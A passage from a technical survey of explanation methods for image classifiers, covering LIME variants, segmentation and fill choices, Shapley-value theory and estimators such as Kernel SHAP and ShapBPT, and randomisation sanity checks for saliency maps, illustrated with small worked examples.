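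Other remedies keep the masks. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs, which can require much more computation. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) addresses runs in which no region stands out because all the coefficients are small and nearly equal. It attributes these runs to plain random sampling. This is plausible because, if each of 60 superpixels has an even chance of being hidden, about 99% of masks hide between 20 and 40. Hardly any of the masked images are then nearly intact or nearly blank.

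In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) found that the weights LIME gives to superpixels can change sign as well as rank between runs. In a photograph of an Egyptian cat, some of the superpixels that counted most strongly for the class in one run counted against it in another. SLICE refits the linear model to thousands of resampled versions of the data, removes superpixels whose weights vary in sign, and repeats until the remaining signs are stable. It also blurs hidden superpixels instead of blackening them. In 20 runs on each of 100 photographs with two networks, SLICE was clearly more consistent than LIME, and blurring contributed more to this than removing unstable superpixels.

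*SLICE* also reports more faithful explanations, but this claim has held up less well than the one about consistency. Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, confirmed the gain in consistency but found that LIME's regions often overlapped better with the outlines of the objects. As with Grad-CAM, though, overlap with an object is a weak test of faithfulness. I worry that SLICE may favour a blur that removes very little, because it picks the strength at which a linear model fits best, and almost any smooth function looks linear if the changes are small enough.

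### Where the superpixels end

If one superpixel covers both stroke pixels of the toy image, LIME gives the stroke a coefficient of 1, and occlusion gives the same answer. The linear model fits all the masks exactly, so the kernel width no longer affects the result. If a superpixel instead joins the second pixel to the third, LIME gives it a coefficient of 0.5 and highlights the third pixel, which contributed nothing relative to black.

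Standard segmentation algorithms such as quickshift, LIME's default, group pixels by colour and position, so they often split an object or merge part of it with the background. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces them with Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. Its method, DSEG-LIME, discards segments smaller than 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a tree (for example, a car above its doors and windscreen) and attaches any leftover area to the nearest segment. It runs LIME on the large segments first. If the user wants more detail, it splits the most important ones into their parts and runs LIME again.

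They compared it with four older algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, with about 21 segments per image, and hid or kept the regions LIME highlighted. They also asked 87 crowd workers to rate the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Segmentation | Class changed when highlighted regions were hidden | Class stayed when only they were shown | Size of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
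| DSEG | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

Hiding DSEG's regions changed the prediction far more often. Their larger size may explain some of this, but the rate rose sharply from quickshift to DSEG while the area rose only modestly. Showing only the highlighted regions worked slightly better with watershed, one of the older algorithms. Repeated runs varied about equally with all five algorithms, so better outlines did not make the explanations more stable at this number of segments.

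The ratings are harder to interpret because Segment Anything draws the outlines that people would draw, so an explanation made from its segments will look sensible almost whatever the classifier does. If the classifier relied on a texture that runs across a dog and the sofa behind it, DSEG-LIME could only highlight the dog and the sofa. Some properties, such as a sepia tone, don't belong to any segment. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not match the model's logic, and that their method may do worse than older segmentation methods where finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

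### What fills the hole

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that removing a superpixel is ill-defined. An image classifier can't take an image with missing pixels, so LIME has to replace them with something. In the paper's example, a network gave a photograph an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog". Filling every superpixel but one with its own average colour lowered the probability only to 77%, while filling them with black lowered it to 9%. The average colours had removed very little, because they kept enough of the edges between superpixels for the network to recognise the dog.

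Smaller superpixels make this worse, because their pixels are more alike. In the toy example each superpixel is a single pixel, so its average colour is its own colour and hiding it does nothing:

| Fill | LIME attribution (equal weights) | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| White | (0, 0, 0.5) | 1 |
| Mid-grey | (0, 0, 0.25) | 1.25 |
| Average colour of the superpixel | (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 |

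Large superpixels have a related problem. Suppose a classifier responds only to the overall brightness of a region, with the same weight on each pixel. Filling the region with its average colour leaves that brightness unchanged, so by Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models the region gets a coefficient of zero, however large the weight. Filling every hidden region with the same colour avoids this, but assumes that the network does not associate that colour with any class. Sokol and Flach add that the edges between hidden and visible parts remain in the image.

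Papers disagree on which colour LIME normally uses to fill masked regions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe grey, Garreau and Mardaoui found the average colour in the software, and Bora and colleagues treated black as the original method's fill. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 40 LIME variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and found no public code for half of them. Many papers compared their variant only with standard LIME, so two papers that both report beating LIME may have beaten different versions of it.

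Whatever the fill, the masked copies are off-distribution images, and they are far from the original despite the word "local" in LIME's name. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues found that the distance from a photograph to its masked copies was about 70% of the distance to an image of all zeros. LIME cannot separate the effect of removing the hidden content from the effect of the hole itself. If every grey hole lowered a class score by 0.1, whatever it covered, LIME would add 0.1 to the coefficient of every superpixel, even though this effect never occurs in an ordinary photograph.

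This also allows deception, since someone could build a classifier that behaves differently on photographs and on images with holes. *S-LIME* mentions a defence that uses a generative network to produce more realistic samples. For photographs, Sokol and Flach would like to cover a segment with another object or paint in the expected background, but they think this is hard to automate unless each segment is a complete object. A convincing fill is still subject to the trade-off that Picard and colleagues found between realism and removing information. If a model replaces a dog's masked ear with another plausible ear, the classifier's score will barely change, and LIME will rate the ear as unimportant.

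## SHAP: Shapley values for image regions

LIME's coefficients don't always add up to the score they explain. For the three-pixel classifier, LIME's linear model predicted 1.75 for an image that scores 1.5. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, fits the same kind of linear model to the same kind of masked images, but weights the images so that the terms add up exactly to the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The resulting numbers are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants.

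### Averaging over every order

Dividing the proceeds is difficult because what one person adds depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is to let the participants join one at a time, credit each with the change in the total when they join, and average this credit over all possible orders. For an image, the participants are pixels or regions and the total is the class score. If v(S) is the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, the Shapley value of region i out of n is

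φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, from the empty set to all the other regions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i, and the difference is what i then adds.

The three-pixel classifier, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(1 − x₃), has only six orders. With black as the fill for hidden pixels, the image (1, 1, 0) gives these credits:

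| Order of appearance | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Whichever stroke pixel appears first raises the score from 0.5 to 1.5, and the other then adds nothing. In every order the credits add up to 1, which is the image's score minus the black image's score. The credits add up to this difference for any model, because each step starts at the score where the previous one ended, so Shapley values are always complete.

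### Three properties and a set of weights

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations with the same form as LIME's linear model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

They call these additive feature attributions, and they showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three older methods based on Shapley values all fit the form. They then asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: for the unmasked image, g equals the model's score.
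- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that revealing region i raises the score by at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, then region i's attribution must not fall.

Missingness has little effect for photographs, because every region is present in the image being explained. Local accuracy and consistency matter more. According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties, so LIME with its usual weights must violate local accuracy or consistency.

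The theorem is missing an assumption, symmetry, which requires two features to get equal credit if they add the same amount to every set of other features. The 1985 result it builds on, by the economist Peyton Young, assumed symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee thought they could drop it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. A method that always adds the features in the same fixed order has all three properties but can give interchangeable pixels different credit. The theorem holds once symmetry is restored, and few people would object to that assumption.

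Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. A mask that keeps k of n regions gets the weight

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep k regions. For ten regions the weights are:

| Regions kept | Number of masks | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
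| 2 | 45 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.0036 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.0018 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 0.36 |

For six to ten visible regions, the weights repeat in reverse order. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original, so a nearly blank image counts least, whereas in SHAP it counts as much as a nearly intact one. The infinite weights force the linear model to match the classifier's score exactly when every region is hidden and when every region is visible.

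For the toy image, the weighted regression gives a base value φ₀ of 0.5 and the attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0), which add up to the correct score of 1.5. LIME with equal weights gave the same three coefficients but a base value of 0.75. SHAP's weights make the total exact but move the error to other masks. When only one stroke pixel is visible, SHAP's linear model predicts 1 although the score is 1.5, an error of 0.5, twice LIME's.

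Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's intuitions about credit. In one story, three men win $1 for each question that the best of them answers correctly. They get 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they win $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, even though the prize would have been the same without the second man. In this story and another about symptoms of an illness, the most common answers from crowd workers agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives. This is decent evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of a fair share, but weaker evidence that they explain an image classifier, because a radiologist who asks why a network predicted "pneumonia" isn't asking how to divide credit fairly.

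### When two features are both needed

Integrated gradients and SHAP both give (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the toy image with a black reference. They differ for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1, 3) with (0, 0) as the reference. The score rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives (1, 0), and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

On the straight path from the reference, the inputs are (α, 3α). The first is always smaller, so only its gradient is nonzero and it gets all the credit. For the Shapley values, we switch each input directly from 0 to its final value. The score stays at 0 until both are on, so whichever input is switched on second gets the full 1. Each is second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

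Integrated gradients thus identifies the bottleneck, the input that limits the score as both grow in proportion. Shapley values divide the score between both inputs because it would drop to 0 without either. A feature can therefore be necessary even if integrated gradients gives it a zero, and increasing a feature with a Shapley value of 0.5 may not raise the score, since raising x₂ from 3 to 4 changes nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. The Shapley answer seems more useful for finding out which regions a classifier needed.

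Sundararajan and Najmi showed that integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed reference satisfy nearly the same axioms. Each is the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms, and the lists differ in one axiom. Shapley values with a fixed reference satisfy demand monotonicity: if a function never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this. At (1, 0.9), it attributes the whole score of 0.9 to x₂, the smaller input. If x₂ rises to 3, the score rises to 1, but the attribution of x₂ falls to 0. The Shapley value of x₂ rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

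Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality instead. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero reference, the score is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, which are in the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs. The Shapley values are 170 and 46.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are also related. If we divide each feature's change into many tiny steps and compute Shapley values with every step as a separate participant, the totals for each feature approach integrated gradients when the function is smooth. The methods therefore differ in whether they change a feature all at once or gradually. For photographs with a black reference, Shapley values use patchworks of original and black regions, while integrated gradients uses dim copies of the photograph.

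### What "absent" means

The formula for the Shapley value takes v(S) as given, but, as with LIME, something has to fill the hidden regions. There are three common choices:

- A fixed fill: hidden regions take a set colour, such as black.
- Independent draws: hidden regions take their content from random training images, regardless of what is visible, and v(S) is the average score. Papers call this the marginal or interventional version.
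- Conditional draws: hidden regions take only content that fits what is visible, so v(S) is the average score of all images that share the visible part.

Sarpong and Commey say this definition is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method. Independent and conditional draws are equivalent when the features are independent of one another, but neighbouring pixels rarely are.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by drawing values for the missing features conditional on the known ones. These conditional draws are hard to compute, so they substitute independent draws, and if the model is close to linear, they replace those with a fixed average. SHAP software therefore usually calculates a different quantity from the one they define.

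To see how much this matters, suppose that the toy classifier's images have a fourth pixel, which its formula ignores. Suppose also that the training data contain only two images, equally common: (1, 1, 0, 1), which scores 1.5, and its negative (0, 0, 1, 0), which scores 0. The Shapley values for (1, 1, 0, 1) are:

| Content of hidden pixels | Base value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
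| White | 1 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| Independent draws | 0.75 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| Conditional draws | 0.75 | (0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19) |

With conditional draws, any single visible pixel reveals which of the two images it belongs to. The first pixel to appear therefore gets the whole increase of 0.75, and the others get nothing. Each pixel comes first in a quarter of the orders, so all four get equal credit, even though the fourth can't affect the score. All four rows contain correct Shapley values, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't help us choose between them.

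### The dispute over conditional draws

Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a defect to give credit to a feature the model ignores. Someone checking a loan model for discrimination might wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of ten measurements, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven.

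They also point out a problem with averaging only over training examples that match exactly. When every feature value is unique to one example, revealing any feature identifies the example, so all features get equal credit whatever the model does. With photographs, the heatmap would be one flat colour, because a patch of 500 pixels almost never recurs exactly. To avoid this, the user has to accept approximate matches or train a model of what images look like, and the attributions then depend on that choice. In the diabetes example, the attributions changed with the definition of a close match.

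Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reach the same conclusion with a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the properties of things in the world from the numbers fed into the model. Even if two properties are correlated, we can change one input without changing the others. To measure an input's effect on the output, we should therefore set it to its actual value and draw the remaining inputs from their usual distribution, independently of that value. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right but their definition was wrong, and later attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were misguided.

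Janzing and colleagues supported this with experiments on linear models, in which independent draws came closer to the true contributions than conditional draws did. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what independent draws give for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two versions differ, but not which is right.

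*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that both versions have serious problems. Independent draws combine features that never occur together, so the attributions depend on how the model handles off-distribution images. Conditional draws avoid this but make the result depend on how many redundant features there are. Suppose either of two regions is enough for a score of 1, so each gets 0.5. If we cut the second region into two halves, each of which can be predicted from the other, then either half is also enough, and all three regions get a third. The first region's credit falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although the classifier and the image are the same.

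Kumar and colleagues also object to Shapley values for models that aren't sums, even if all features are independent. If a model multiplies two features that each average zero, the two always get equal credit. With values of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. They find this uninformative because it ignores the size of the features. But equal credit is reasonable if the question is about removing a feature, because replacing either one with its average would bring the product to zero.

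One reply, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), argues that the right version depends on the purpose, and gives an example of each. The first example is a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of the top ones with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent draws. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model independent draws measure a feature's importance by replacing it with its average. But a rejected applicant would want to know which changes lower the predicted risk most.

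In their other example, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about biology. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, some of which may be the real causes. Using conditional draws spread the credit over the group and identified more of the 40 genes. They add that training a model to spread its weights over correlated genes, and then using independent draws, can give a similar benefit.

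SHAP is usually applied to image classifiers to explain a particular network, and Chen and colleagues recommend independent draws for that. Conditional draws can still be used to answer a different question, such as whether a hospital's marker would let someone guess the diagnosis, even if this network doesn't use it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes accounting for how features influence one another in the world. For a linear model with two features that are correlated only through a common cause, this gives the same result as drawing the features independently. Pixels seem to fit this case. Two neighbouring pixels are both brown because they show the same dog, and neither makes the other brown.

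Shapley values can mislead even when features are independent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions of yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A milder version of the problem occurs with a simple "or". Suppose the score is 1 if pixel 1 or pixel 2 is bright and 0 otherwise, and only pixel 1 is bright in the image. Pixel 1 alone then guarantees the score. If each hidden pixel is bright half the time, the Shapley values are 3/8 for pixel 1 and −1/8 for pixel 2. Pixel 2 gets a negative value because, in the orders where it is revealed first, learning that it is dark makes a high score less likely. These values are correct, but showing pixel 2 in blue on a heatmap would suggest that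 something in this image counted against the class.

### Too many pixels

A 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 pixels, so it has about 10^15,104 possible masks. Calculating the credits for even one random order takes 50,176 runs of the classifier. SHAP methods for images therefore use fewer participants, estimate the values instead of calculating them exactly, or both.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats superpixels as the participants, samples masks according to the weights above and fits the regression. This estimates the superpixels' Shapley values for a given fill and works for any classifier. Using more masks improves the estimates but can't correct a poor segmentation.

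Deep SHAP is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It calculates Shapley values for small components, such as a single ReLU or a max-pooling unit, and combines them in a backward pass as DeepLIFT does. The resulting values are exact for linear networks but approximate for others. Sundararajan and Najmi show that these values, like those from layer-wise relevance propagation, can also depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs.

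Gradient SHAP picks a random reference image and a random point on the line between it and the input image. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the input minus the reference, and averages many such products. Despite its name, it estimates integrated gradients averaged over references, which can differ from the Shapley values. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero reference, it would give (1, 0), while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

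FastSHAP and ViT-Shapley train a second network to predict an image's Shapley values in one pass. The network is trained with the same weighted regression loss as Kernel SHAP, so it doesn't need exact Shapley values as training examples. ViT-Shapley is a version for vision transformers, with image patches as the participants. Training takes a lot of computation, but producing each map afterwards takes little.

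Both methods normally also use a stand-in for the classifier, trained to predict its output from a partly masked image. At best, the stand-in predicts the classifier's average output over images that share the visible part. The maps then approximate conditional Shapley values, and may assign credit to regions that the classifier does not use.

### Trees of regions

Partition SHAP repeatedly divides the image instead of using regions fixed in advance. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, then cuts each half the same way, and so on, which produces a tree of rectangles. It then computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for participants who belong to groups. While it divides the credit within one half of the image, it keeps the other half either entirely visible or entirely hidden, so it needs far fewer masks.

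*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm. The number of runs needed to explore the whole tree to depth d still grows as 4ᵈ, so Partition SHAP works within a fixed budget and keeps splitting the region with the most credit. When the budget runs out, it divides each remaining region's credit evenly among that region's pixels. A region with strong evidence both for and against the class may have a total credit near zero, so the method may never split it.

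Owen values can also differ from Shapley values. Suppose that any one of three pixels is enough for a score of 1. Each pixel then has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the tree first separates pixel 1 from pixels 2 and 3, the Owen values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Pixel 1 gets twice as much credit as each of the others because of the tree's first split, even though all three pixels affect the score in the same way.

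ShapBPT replaces the rectangles with regions that follow the picture. Starting from single pixels, it repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest value of

(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

until only one region is left. This produces a tree in which patches of similar colour stay together. ShapBPT then works down the tree in the same way as Partition SHAP. Because a few cuts often suffice to separate an object from its background, it needs fewer runs.

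Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven tasks, including classification with convolutional networks and transformers. With only 100 runs per image, it did better than most of the other methods. In one task, the "classifier" returned the fraction of an object's pixels that were visible, so the correct Shapley values are known to be equal for every pixel of the object and zero for the background. ShapBPT's success on this task is good evidence that it finds outlines efficiently, but a tree built from colour is best suited to a model that responds to whole objects. If a network relies on a faint texture that crosses several objects, the tree may be no better than rectangles.

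They also asked 20 people to rank four maps of the same image by how much each helped them understand the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and Partition SHAP in 6%. Partition SHAP and ShapBPT estimate the same kind of value with the same number of runs, so the shape of the regions probably explains most of the difference between their rankings.

### Segments as participants

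In *Explain Any Concept* (2023), Sun, Ma and colleagues use Segment Anything's outlines, so the participants are whole objects or parts such as a dog's head. This leaves fewer participants, but the researchers still wanted 50,000 random samples per image, which took more than 24 hours with the original classifier.

They therefore train a small substitute for the classifier on each image. It takes a mask, predicts the activations that enter the classifier's last layer, and passes them through a copy of that layer. They train it on the classifier's outputs for some masked copies of the image. This cut the time to about four minutes. The result approximates the substitute's Shapley values, so its quality depends on how well the substitute imitates the classifier on masked copies of that image.

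Sun and colleagues tested the ranking of regions on a ResNet-50. They revealed the regions of a masked image from most to least important (insertion), or hid them in the same order (deletion), and averaged the probability of the class along the way. The other methods used ordinary superpixels. On ImageNet the results were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
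| Explain Any Concept | 83.4 | 23.8 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 25.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 25.3 |
| Gradient SHAP | 64.7 | 41.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 64.5 | 26.6 |

Kernel SHAP also uses Shapley values but did worse than LIME on both tests, so Explain Any Concept's lead seems more likely to come from its better regions than from Shapley values. The regions probably also explain its result in a study with six graduate students. Three students judged each image, and for 137 of 200 images a majority of them chose Explain Any Concept's explanation as the most understandable.

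Sun and colleagues also tried a linear model as the substitute. In the insertion test on ImageNet, it took 36 seconds per image instead of 245 and scored 78.1 instead of 81.8. The Shapley values of a linear model of masks are its coefficients, so this faster version is close to running LIME on Segment Anything's regions.

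## Tests of whether a heatmap reflects the model

Nobody knows what the correct heatmap for a real network looks like, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. They change the network and check whether the heatmap changes too, or they remove the highlighted pixels and check whether the prediction changes.

Looking at the map is a poor substitute for these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps of an Inception v3 network with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

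### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a network if it stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned. They took a trained Inception v3 and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output to the input, in 17 stages. After each stage they redrew the map and compared it with the original. They also randomised one block at a time while keeping the others intact, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST.

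"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a separate test, in which a new network was trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. A large enough network can memorise random labels, and this one reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

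| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map changes somewhat, but still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, also stayed the same under random weights.

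Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the weights in several blocks. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values. With the signs included, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Integrated gradients can highlight the shapes in an image even when the model's weights are random, as a linear model shows. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the method gives pixel i the value wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), its weight times its difference from the reference. For the three-pixel image (1, 1, 0) with a black reference, the values are (w₁, w₂, 0). Random weights change the size and sign of the first two values, but the third is always zero, so the two bright pixels stand out in almost any such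 model. In a photograph, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) likewise makes the map resemble the picture.

Many programs draw only the absolute values, which discards the signs, the part of the map that changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients passes the test when the signs are kept. This shows that the method's output depends on the model, but a person who sees a bird in the heatmap still can't conclude from it that the network recognised a bird.

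### Why edges appear without learning

Plain gradients can also draw edges in a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that has a single convolutional layer. It slides one small filter w over the image x, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

score = Σ ReLU(w ∗ x), summed over all positions

The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that touch it, counting only positions where the ReLU is on. In an area of uniform brightness, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so the ReLUs are all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some ReLUs are on and others are off, so the gradient varies from pixel to pixel.

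A single row of pixels is enough to see it. Suppose the filter has the arbitrary weights −2, 1 and 0.5 for the pixel to the left, the pixel itself and the pixel to the right, and the row goes from dark to bright in the middle:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter output before the ReLU | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
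| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The row continues at the same brightness on both sides. Only the two ReLUs at the edge are on, so the gradient map marks only the edge, even though nobody trained this filter to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in stacks of convolutional layers, but they didn't prove it.

Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that under certain conditions guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights. Because the heatmap is then a partial copy of the photograph, it highlights the object pictured.

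### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can also stay the same after a network's weights are randomized because the trained and random networks respond to the same part of the image. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so both networks may respond to it, and a good method would then highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore argue that the choice of task confounds the test. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs often show one centred object.

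They designed tasks for which the correct map is known and should differ from that of a random network. In one, they paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. Only the photograph from one group of five classes, here the espresso, determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the same network before fine-tuning. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to a handwritten digit and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both methods highlighted the object each network was trained to name.

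So guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model, and saying it "fails the sanity check" is too strong. But most people use heatmaps on ordinary photographs, where its maps for trained and untrained networks do look alike. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the check, done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

The results of these tests depend on the network as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three object detectors and scored how much the maps changed under random weights. All four methods they tried tied on EfficientDet-D0, and tied again at a lower score on SSD. The methods differed only on Faster R-CNN, where guided backpropagation scored far below integrated gradients. The scores are weak evidence because they rest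 on visual inspection of 15 detections. However, it follows from the definition of guided backpropagation that it reduces to the plain gradient on EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs for it to modify.

Binder and colleagues object to the way the test measures change. One of its measures is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and depends on the covariance between them. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore pass almost perfectly, even though it explained nothing. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so the test makes them look better than they are.

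Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top down leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the score depend on it, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into the next layer through random weights. Their theorem shows that if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%. Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores.

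A conflict between two tests prompted Binder and colleagues' paper. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly under randomisation. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, the patches these methods had ranked highest mattered more to the prediction than those ranked highest by gradients or integrated gradients.

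Several of the researchers helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the debate, but their mathematical points do not depend on that. The blurring experiment is less decisive because blurring mainly removes edges and texture, so a method that highlights edges could do well even if its maps reflected little about the network. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are imperfect too. They advise using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

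Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before making the comparison, so that noise in the maps improves a method's score less. Gradient methods scored worse, as expected, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18.

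Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

change in complexity = (entropy of the new map − entropy of the old map) / entropy of the old map

The entropy is calculated from a histogram of the map's values and is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. The histogram ignores where those values are in the image. If the highlight moved from a dog to a sofa when the network lost its learned weights, but the distribution of values stayed the same, the method would score zero even though any user would notice the change. None of the ten methods tested was consistently best across the networks and data sets.

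### Removing pixels in order

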